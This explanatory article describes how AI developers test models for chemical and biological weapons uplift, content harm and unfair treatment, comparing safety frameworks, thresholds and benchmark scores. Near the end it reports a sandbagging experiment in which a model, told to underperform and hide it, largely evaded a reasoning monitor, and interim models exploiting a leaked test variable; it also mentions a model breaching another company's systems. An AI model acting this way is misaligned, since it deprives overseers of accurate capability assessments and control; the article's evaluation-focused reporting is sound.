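# How AI developers test for chemical and biological risk, harmful content and unfair treatment

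## What are the three kinds of risk, and what does it mean to test for them?

Companies that build advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, test each model for harm before they release it and keep monitoring it afterwards. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write and carry out tasks on a computer. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines evaluation as measuring how an AI system performs or what impact it has. Safety evaluation is the part that concerns harm. A directed test has four steps. The evaluator picks a target, such as bias, turns it into something observable, such as how often a model links an occupation to one gender, measures it, and judges whether the result is good enough. That judgement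 requires a standard for what counts as "fair" or "safe enough", which measurement cannot supply.

### The three domains

Chemical and biological risk is the risk that a model helps someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon. Developers often group these weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN. For example, someone with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot for help with a dangerous pathogen. The important measure is uplift, meaning how much better that person does with the model than with the other tools available, such as a search engine and a textbook. A model that only repeats information found in any library gives very little uplift.

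Content harm is harm caused or made easier by what a model writes, shows or says. Examples include hate, sexual content involving minors and encouragement of self-harm. If a teenager tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself, the reply can go wrong by being cold as well as by being dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report that accompanies the company's flagship model, describes a design that steers such a teenager towards parents, counsellors or other trusted people.

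Sociotechnical harm arises from a system together with the people and institutions that use it. For example, two applicants with the same record but different names might ask a model for career advice, and it might suggest management to one and clerical work to the other. Each answer may be polite and sensible on its own, so the unfairness is visible only when the two are compared.

The borders between these domains are partly a matter of convention. Weidinger, Rauh and their co-authors sorted the harms of generative AI into six areas. One of them includes both the misrepresentation of groups and hateful output, so it spans sociotechnical harm and content harm. Their scheme also splits weapons risk, putting hazardous information in one area and deliberate misuse in another.

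### The model and the product around it

A model is the trained program. People use it through a product, which adds filters, monitoring and rules about accounts. OpenAI describes its approach as layered, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline detection of abuse.

A refusal is a response in which the model declines the user's request. Many responses fall between full help and complete refusal, so OpenAI instead scores "safe completions", which are responses that stay within its content policy, whether they refuse or help in part. A model can also fail by over-refusing, which means declining a harmless request, such as a student's question about how a vaccine works.

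For biology, the layers outside the model work roughly as follows. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text by topic, scans the conversation. If the topic is sensitive, a second, slower model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Users who keep trying to get blocked responses may have their accounts reviewed, restricted or banned. Vetted life-science organisations can apply for wider access, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

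Because of these layers, a test score is hard to interpret without knowing which protections were on. OpenAI tested its models without production classifiers against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse. On the high-risk biology prompts, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused unsafe help 5.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. Because the classifiers were off and the prompts came from attack programs instructed to break OpenAI's earlier models, the 5.8% figure does not measure how often the older product would refuse such help to ordinary users. By contrast, OpenAI ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for minors in place.

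### How bad and how often

Severity is how much damage one event does, and frequency is how often such events happen. A biological attack might never happen, but a single one could kill a great many people. A slight bias in career advice does little harm to any one applicant but may recur across millions of conversations. Multiplying severity by frequency gives the expected harm, but it is useful to consider them separately because they have to be tested for in different ways.

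If a harmful reply turned up once in every 100,000 conversations, a product handling 100 million conversations a day would produce 1,000 harmful replies daily. Yet an evaluator sampling conversations at random would need about 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, an account of practice at Google DeepMind, mention that tests for rare harms can push the limits of the computing systems that run them. An evaluator can find failures much faster by using deliberately hard prompts, but can then no longer estimate how common those failures are.

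Another reason small harms are hard to detect is that an effect may be too slight to notice in any one person's use of a system but clear across a whole society, as Weidinger and colleagues observed in 2023. For mass-casualty events, developers have no record of frequency to consult, and nobody would want to wait for such a record, so they assess in advance what the model can do.

In the 2024 account, Weidinger and colleagues add distribution, meaning who bears the harm, to scale and severity. This matters most for unfair treatment, since low average harm can hide heavy harm to one group. None of the three domains is consistently high or low in scale or severity. For example, a reply that encourages a suicide can lead to a death, and that situation may arise every day in a product with enough users.

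### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures the best performance testers can draw out of a model. A behaviour test measures what the model does when someone prompts it in a given way, with its training to refuse left in place. An impact study examines what happens to people or institutions when they use the system. In the case of the novice and the pathogen, a capability test checks whether the model can find the fault in a failed virology experiment. A behaviour test checks whether it refuses to help the novice, and an impact study compares how far novices get with and without the model.

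Capability and behaviour need separate tests because a refusal counts differently in each. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 322 questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on troubleshooting virology experiments. The model scored 55.78%. Because a model that refuses to answer may well know the answer, OpenAI also counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 63.11%. In a behaviour test, refusing a dangerous request is the result the developer wants. Even the adjusted score does not establish how capable the model is. OpenAI treats its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, since better prompting or further training might draw out more.

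Researchers use these terms differently. Weidinger and colleagues use "capability" for almost any test of a system in isolation, so they would call a count of stereotypes in a model's output a capability evaluation, whereas here it is a behaviour test.

### The four common instruments

The cheapest method is a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark. Testers give every model the same prompts, and a grader (a person or another model) marks the answers. Examples include SecureBio's virology questions and BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about bias that Google DeepMind used on its Gemini models. A benchmark can test capability or behaviour, depending on the questions and how the grader treats refusals. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but once the questions leak into training data, a model may score highly only because it was trained on them.

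In red teaming, people or programs actively try to make a model misbehave and change their approach as it responds. The result depends heavily on how long they keep trying. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would have about a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of passing a test with 100 attempts. Red teaming is good at finding weaknesses, but it does not show how often ordinary users will encounter them. For that reason, Google DeepMind, which made most of its safety tests adversarial to some degree, also measured unsafe behaviour under the kind of use it expected.

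In trials with human participants, researchers observe people instead of model outputs. In the simplest design, they divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how both do on a task. Such trials can show how a product affects people before its public release, but they are slow and expensive. They are also sharply limited by ethics, since researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon or expose distressed teenagers to harmful replies. At Google DeepMind, a committee on human behavioural research reviews proposed evaluations that involve people.

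The last instrument is monitoring after release, in which developers follow reported incidents, complaints and patterns of use. It is the only one of the four that covers real users pursuing their own purposes, but the harm may already have happened by the time developers learn of it. Weidinger and colleagues connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, when it is harder to change. They conclude that developers should test at several points, beginning during training.

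### Whether a test measures the right thing

A careful, repeatable test can still mislead if it lacks validity. A test has internal validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity if its result holds outside the test.

A well-known failure of the first kind involved tests that measured harmful stereotyping in language models by the association between pairs of words. When Blodgett and colleagues examined the pairs in 2021, they found that some were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", but a model could still get a bad score for associating them. Translation creates a similar problem, because a set of insults translated from English may miss what is offensive in another culture.

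The same question applies to the biology tests. OpenAI chose troubleshooting questions because it hypothesises that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. This seems plausible, but if it is wrong, a high score is much weaker evidence of danger than it appears.

A test lacks external validity when its conditions differ from real use. OpenAI built its main content benchmarks from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Scores on these benchmarks can show that one model handles hard cases better than another, but not how often the product will fail in ordinary use.

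Google DeepMind withholds some prompts from the team that develops the model, so the team cannot tune the model to the test. It also varies prompts to imitate different users. Weidinger and colleagues recommend measuring the same harm with several tests. If the results disagree, the tests probably use different definitions of the harm.

### System cards, safety frameworks and the word "safety"

Developers publish test results in a system card (some call it a model card), a report on a model's tests and safeguards that comes out with the model. A card can change after publication. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's card on September 3, 2026, and later that month corrected some of the health scores because it had misconfigured the original tests.

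A safety framework is a set of rules that a developer writes for its models in general. It ties severe risks to capability thresholds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines these in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as levels at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. METR counted twelve developers with such a framework, in an edition that predates Google DeepMind's current framework.

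Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The previous version, from September 2025, left "other risks" to Google's wider responsibility and safety practices. "Frontier safety" in this sense includes help with a biological weapon, but not normally biased career advice. "Safety" alone is often much broader, sometimes within the same company. Google DeepMind's 2024 account uses "safety evaluation" for tests of child safety, representational bias and AI-assisted bioweapons. OpenAI calls its framework for severe harms the Preparedness Framework, while its *Safety* news page lists both new protections for teenagers and a tool for stopping AI workloads.

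## How do developers and lawmakers divide the risks?

Developers cover a small group of risks, including help with biological weapons, in safety frameworks with capability thresholds. They handle hate, self-harm and unfair treatment separately, mainly through rules on how a model should behave and policies on how customers may use it. A threshold takes effect only once a model is capable enough, whereas a rule about self-harm applies however capable the model is.

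### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even then, OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to the severe harm.
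- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who might do what with the AI, that ends in severe harm.
- Net new: without advanced AI, the same actor could not bring about the outcome at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

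OpenAI tracks three areas on this basis: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. A biological attack fits the criteria well. The risk is net new if a novice could not have made the pathogen with the tools of 2021, and nobody can take back a pathogen once it is spreading.

Nuclear weapons could kill thousands of people, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the tracked group. Much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It now lists these capabilities as a "research category", a label for areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria for tracking. In the meantime, it checks whether its models refuse high-risk questions about building such weapons,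 which tests their behaviour rather than their capability.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area it tracks. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI considers a model High if it gives "novices" meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is not quite a complete beginner. It compares this novice with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If the baseline were instead the tools available at release, the measured uplift could shrink every year because rival chatbots had improved.

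A model can reach Critical in two ways. It might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top danger class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Or it might make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention, once someone connects it to tools and laboratory equipment. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats can be more severe than chemical ones, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This seems a sensible use of effort, but a model that had become dangerous only in chemistry would be harder to catch.

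### The announced revision

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The document came out on August 18, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence had suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already under way.

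The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework seems to remain the latest. In it, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But when OpenAI placed Astra at that level on September 1, 2026, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was working on a framework to codify its new "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. By November 18, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release.

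These changes concern how OpenAI contains and monitors its models. OpenAI did not propose a new list of harms in the August announcement, so the five criteria are still the best guide to which harms it considers severe.

### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic set their levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) centers on thresholds called "critical capability levels". To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need for that to happen. It has set critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.

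Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. In CBRN, a model reaches the tracked level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm. It reaches the critical level if its help to the same actors adds to the expected harm at a severe scale. Google DeepMind measures this help against a world without generative AI, so its baseline, like OpenAI's, does not rise as rival models improve.

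The tracked levels lower the threshold, but so far only for CBRN and for the risk that a model escapes human control, both of which were already frontier safety concerns. The company says it may add tracked levels for other risks as its threat models develop.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers giving people with a basic technical background significant help with known weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

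| Developer | Lower level for chemical and biological risk | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps people with basic training create known threats | Critical: helps an expert create a new threat, or completes the process without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked: helps actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm | Critical: helps the same actors, with additional expected harm at a severe scale |
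| Anthropic | CB-1: helps people with basic training make known weapons | CB-2: helps make novel weapons with potentially far greater damage |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI use the word "critical" differently. Google DeepMind's critical level concerns actors with limited resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. OpenAI also defines its levels by what a person could do with the model, while Google DeepMind adds a judgement about how much harm would follow. Two companies could therefore agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether it has reached a threshold, because one thinks attacks are less likely.

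### The division inside a system card

The system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how OpenAI divides these risks in practice. It is still a useful guide, although OpenAI has since described a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

| Part of the card | What OpenAI tests there | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | Replies to difficult prompts, protections for users under 18, responses to images, actions taken with tools | Mostly content harm |
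| Robustness | Resistance to jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and to malicious instructions hidden in outside material | Mixed |
| Health | Quality of medical answers, and long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | Content harm and wider effects on users |
| Hallucinations | Factual errors in conversations that users had flagged | Reliability |
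| Alignment | Whether the model respects restrictions and is honest about its work | Loss of control |
| Preparedness | Capabilities in the tracked areas, including the virology questions | Severe harm |

OpenAI's card covers biology in two places. Tests of what the model can do are part of the preparedness work, while tests of whether it refuses to help are under "Robustness", next to violence. Self-harm appears under both "Model safety" and "Health". The card is therefore organized by testing method as much as by kind of harm, and a reader who wants everything on one harm has to look in several parts.

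The standards differ too. In its content tests, OpenAI checks whether the model's responses and actions comply with the company's safety policies, which can vary by user. Teenagers get stricter limits than adults on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and access to age-restricted goods. The biology threshold does not vary in this way because it concerns what the model could enable someone to do, rather than whether a particular reply was suitable for its recipient.

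Many of the content rules are based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values, including minimising harm. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The Model Spec is therefore an aim for how a model behaves, unlike the Preparedness Framework, which sets a condition for releasing it.

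The Preparedness Framework also does not cover fairness. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI explains why it stopped tracking persuasion and says in the same passage that its work on preventing bias in its products, like its work on emotional well-being and influence operations, continues elsewhere.

### Persuasion, a risk that changed category

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). At the Critical level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

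In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI explained in the framework that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards that show where a piece of media came from, and that the risks of persuasion do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

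The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that no societal response could cope with a model able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. He thinks other parts of OpenAI should handle moderate persuasion risks, but that the framework should cover the more extreme ones because its purpose is to track dangers long before they become problems.

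His objection works well against OpenAI's first reason. A label that shows a video's origin does little about a private conversation that slowly changes someone's mind. Biological risk also needs a response from society. In its entry for Critical biological capability, OpenAI commits to contributing to pandemic preparedness, and nobody thinks this is a reason to drop biology from the framework. The need for a wider response therefore cannot be what distinguishes the two risks.

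OpenAI's second reason is stronger, given its definition, because it is hard to say how many deaths or dollars of damage a manipulated election causes. But that difficulty depends on the units OpenAI chose. Someone who thinks the loss of a fair election is itself a severe harm will see the result as a gap in the definition, not as evidence that the risk is small.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with additional expected harm at a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It also notes that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than some other harms and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It considers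 these reasons to avoid very costly security for the model, but still recommends the same security level as for CBRN. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, a harm's slow development is a reason not to track the risk at all.

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's documents on May 28, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how its practices meet new legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's own approach. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives election interference as one example.

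OpenAI brought manipulation back as a risk category because of a legal duty, but did not set tiers for it. It divides cyber, CBRN and loss-of-control risks into three tiers each, and its upper two CBRN tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as being at an early stage and argues that monitoring after release may suit many of these risks better than testing before it. It did not commit itself to a level of persuasive ability that would be too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards.

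OpenAI presents its voluntary Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go beyond the law. But the framework leaves out manipulation, a risk that the legal document covers.

### What the law covers

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework mainly for two sets of rules. One is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The other is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The code lists four systemic risks for the most capable models: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

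The legal threshold for harm is much lower than OpenAI's own. According to OpenAI, the legal test includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. That dollar figure is hundreds of times lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would meet the legal test but fall well short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's voluntary definition. The company acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

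Even with the lower number, the test does not cover ordinary content harm, because it requires a "single incident". If 60 people killed themselves over a year after a chatbot encouraged them in 60 separate conversations, the total would exceed 50 deaths, but it would be hard to call them a single incident.

European lawmakers deal with content harm and discrimination through other provisions. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force in July 2026, adds bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. From December 2, 2026, the bans apply regardless of how many people an image might harm or whether the model is unusually capable, so they also cover small, cheap image generators.

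The Act addresses discrimination largely through its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for decisions about jobs, education and credit. The Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a year or more after the bans on imagery take effect. Employers remain bound by ordinary discrimination law in the meantime.

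In EU law, the rules on weapons risk apply to the model, the new bans apply to what a system produces, and the duties on discrimination depend on what someone uses it for. The same general-purpose model could come under all of them. This also affects who has to do the testing. The model's developer can test whether it helps with a pathogen before anyone else uses it, but often will not know which company will later use it to sort job applications, or how.

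### Which harms the criteria leave out

OpenAI's criteria exclude some harms no matter how much damage they do in total. Biased career advice, for example, is a plausible and measurable harm, and its total damage could be large. But it does not easily meet the "net new" criterion, because people discriminated against each other long before 2021, or the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because the damage builds up gradually.

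OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it at the same scale or cost. A model that screened applicants for thousands of employers could spread a single bias much further than any one prejudiced manager, so this might count as new. Each suicide is irreversible, although a developer can correct a pattern of bad replies before more people die. OpenAI's definitions leave it unclear whether such harms meet the criteria, because OpenAI does not specify whether "the outcome" means one death or the whole pattern.

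A capability threshold is useful when models below it are fairly safe and models above it are not. This is roughly true of help with novel pathogens, which a weak model cannot give. For unfair treatment, there is no obvious level of capability below which models are safe. A weak model can associate nurses with women, and a stronger one may do so less often or in ways that are harder to notice. A rule that applies only to highly capable models would miss the weak model.

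The safeguards in these frameworks also assume particular causes of harm. OpenAI plans for two main ways severe harm could happen: a malicious user exploits the model, or the model causes harm autonomously because it is misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions. But a model can rank job candidates unfairly even when the employer honestly wants the best candidate and the model follows instructions. Checking the employer's identity or blocking jailbreaks would not make that ranking fairer.

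OpenAI has a reasonable case for dividing the risks this way. It set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It also points out that experience with past products is a good guide to existing risks, but that a developer may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. By contrast, a developer can find and correct biased advice or poor replies to teenagers by watching how people use the product.

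This case depends on someone finding the failures. A company will probably notice if its chatbot produces openly hateful text, because users complain and post screenshots. But an applicant who receives slightly worse advice because of her name has no second answer to compare it with, so she is unlikely to report it.

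## How do developers test whether a model could help make a chemical or biological weapon?

Developers test indirectly whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because a direct test would require somebody to try to make one. They identify the step most likely to stop an attacker, write a harmless test of the skill it requires, and compare the model's score with those of trained scientists.

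### From a threat model to a threshold

OpenAI's virology test of GPT-6 Astra is an example of this. For the High level, the threat model is a novice who wants to make a known biological threat, and the suspected bottleneck is laboratory skill. That skill includes tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down, and troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment went wrong.

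The next step is to find a proxy, meaning a harmless task that requires the same skill. OpenAI uses the 322 SecureBio questions. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed these questions. Each one describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, since there are 15 possible selections from four statements and 1,023 from ten.

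Human experts then take the same test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions from their own specialities. The 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and uses to estimate the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI calls this score an "indicative threshold" because exceeding it is a reason to treat a model as High but is not enough on its own.

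Comparing the model with experts is relevant to the High level, which is about novices, because if a model troubleshoots better than most virologists, a novice who has it can get advice that would otherwise require a virologist. Only a trial with people can show whether the novice would ask the right questions and carry out the answers correctly.

### How GPT-6 Astra scored

OpenAI ran four tests of this kind on Astra. The last column counts refused questions as correct.

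| Test | Format | Human comparison | Threshold | Score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions, select all true statements | 36 experts | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions, short answers | 19 experts | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 questions, four choices each | Consensus of experts | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
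| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions, short answers | 12 experts | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

ProtocolQA is the only one of the four tests on which Astra stayed below the threshold under both scoring methods. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote it as a multiple-choice test. Each question presents a well-known published laboratory procedure with a glaring error inserted, describes the bad result and asks how to fix it. OpenAI removed the answer choices, which makes the test harder and closer to what a person in a laboratory would face.

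For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. They then wrote three questions about each procedure. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in its training data. The errors in the questions are also subtler than those in ProtocolQA.

Astra's performance relative to the experts was better on these private procedures than on the published ones. If it were mostly repeating memorised text, one would expect the opposite. The comparison is rough because different experts took the two tests, but it makes the TroubleshootingBench result harder to dismiss as memorisation.

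Some thresholds are also firmer than others. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best person's score, so recruiting a couple of different experts could have changed it noticeably. For the tacit-knowledge threshold, OpenAI instead took the most common expert answer to each question, and these answers were right 80% of the time. A group's most common answer is usually better than most of its members' answers, so this is probably a stricter standard than one good expert's score.

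### What should a refused question count for?

Before any adjustment, Astra passed two of the four thresholds. After it, Astra passed three, because the verdict on tacit knowledge had flipped.

Astra's score rose from 38 of 60 questions (63.33%) to 54 (90%) because OpenAI counted as correct 16 questions that Astra had refused or only partly answered. The threshold of 80% requires 48 correct answers, so the result depends on whether Astra could have answered at least 10 of those 16 correctly. Guessing at random among the four choices would have added about four correct answers, for a score of 70%. Astra would have scored about 86% if it had done as well on the 16 as on the other 44.

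OpenAI can't tell from the test which of these is closer to the truth, and it assumes the one that makes the model look most capable. This is reasonable when missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. But a model that refused everything would get a refusal-adjusted score of 100% however little it knew, so the adjusted score becomes less informative as refusals increase. Astra refused notably more on some of these tests than earlier models. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than to greater knowledge of biology.

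SecureBio leaves out refused questions and reports the share of the rest that the model got right. This method would give the 86% figure on the tacit-knowledge test. However, the questions a model answers may not be typical of the whole set. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests but got the highest scores on those they did answer. If a model refuses 90% of a test, its score comes from the remaining tenth, and those questions might be easier than the others.

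Refusals can also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts ranging from harmless topics to ones SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to 57%. A capability score that depends on refusals may therefore vary with the date of the test, even if the model's knowledge has not changed.

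### Helpful-only models and the lower bound

A more direct solution is to test a helpful-only model, a version that has not been trained to refuse. SecureBio also calls these models "railfree" in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. If such a model gets a question wrong, the tester has less reason to suspect that it could have answered correctly but refused.

For the Critical level, OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only version of Astra because it has trained the normal version to refuse in many of the areas involved. But the version without refusals does not always score higher. It scored 0.35 on a test about protein function, compared with 0.40 for normal Astra, and 0.45 on one about viruses entering cells, compared with 0.42. This suggests that the two versions differ in more than their willingness to answer, or that scores vary somewhat between runs.

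OpenAI calls the refusal-adjusted score an upper bound on performance in a given run, because it assumes the model knew every answer it withheld. The evaluations can still give a lower bound on capability, because better prompts or further training might get the model to correctly answer questions it got wrong.

Test results may also understate what a model can do, because a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

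OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, so the experiment is not evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed on the biology tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was secretly trying to underperform.

### Testing for new threats

The Critical level requires a different threat model because it concerns an expert who wants to develop something new, or a model that can do all the work without human intervention. A lack of practical laboratory skill is less likely to hold back an expert. OpenAI thinks important bottlenecks include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens.

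OpenAI's four current tests address design. In each, the model predicts the results of a biology experiment that scientists have already run, and the company compares the predictions with the laboratory measurements.

| Test | What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not reported |
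| SHP2 | How small changes affect the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Results of an experiment with stand-in viruses that cannot reproduce | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid | Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | 9.40 (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The scores use different scales. For AAV packaging, OpenAI measures how closely the model's ranking of the variants matches the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For SHP2, a score of 0.40 means the predictions account for about 40% of the variation in the measurements. On the phage test, the model assigns a probability to every possible mutation, and its score is worse if it gives low probabilities to the mutations that appeared.

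The last three tests are new and use unpublished laboratory data, so the model can't have found the answers online. This was harder to ensure for SHP2, a protein scientists have studied extensively. OpenAI gave the model the measurements for about half the mutations, including the well-studied ones, and asked it to predict the rest.

Unlike the tests at the High level, these tests have no human baseline. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts. For the phage test, it also used a simple statistical method that predicts mutations from those that recurred in other runs of the experiment. For the AAV packaging test, it relied on guidance from internal and external experts. OpenAI says the thresholds were difficult to set and expects to change them.

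These thresholds are therefore experts' informed opinions about what score would be worrying, whereas the High thresholds come from scores that people achieved. The difference matters most for AAV packaging, where Astra came fairly close. If the experts had recommended 0.5 instead of 0.6, Astra would have reached the threshold. On the other three tests, it scored far enough below that a moderate change in the threshold would have made no difference.

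### Why OpenAI retired two older tests

OpenAI also reported Astra's results on two tests that it was about to retire. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one candidate was correct each time, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some interim versions worked it out from the name of an environment variable (a setting in the test's software), which included "single_true".

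This leak is serious because it reveals that one of the five answers is correct, so a model can pick at random and be right 20% of the time, when the threshold was only 30%. The final version of Astra scored 0.0%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6% and the 20% expected from random guessing. This score is probably not a good measure of Astra's knowledge of proteins.

The other retired test involved designing DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins. OpenAI compared the model's designs with those of a freely available tool and set the threshold at winning 90% of the comparisons. Astra won 11.27%. OpenAI scored the designs using another AI model's predictions rather than laboratory experiments, so a high score could have meant either that Astra had become better at biology or that it had learned to copy the other model's mistakes.

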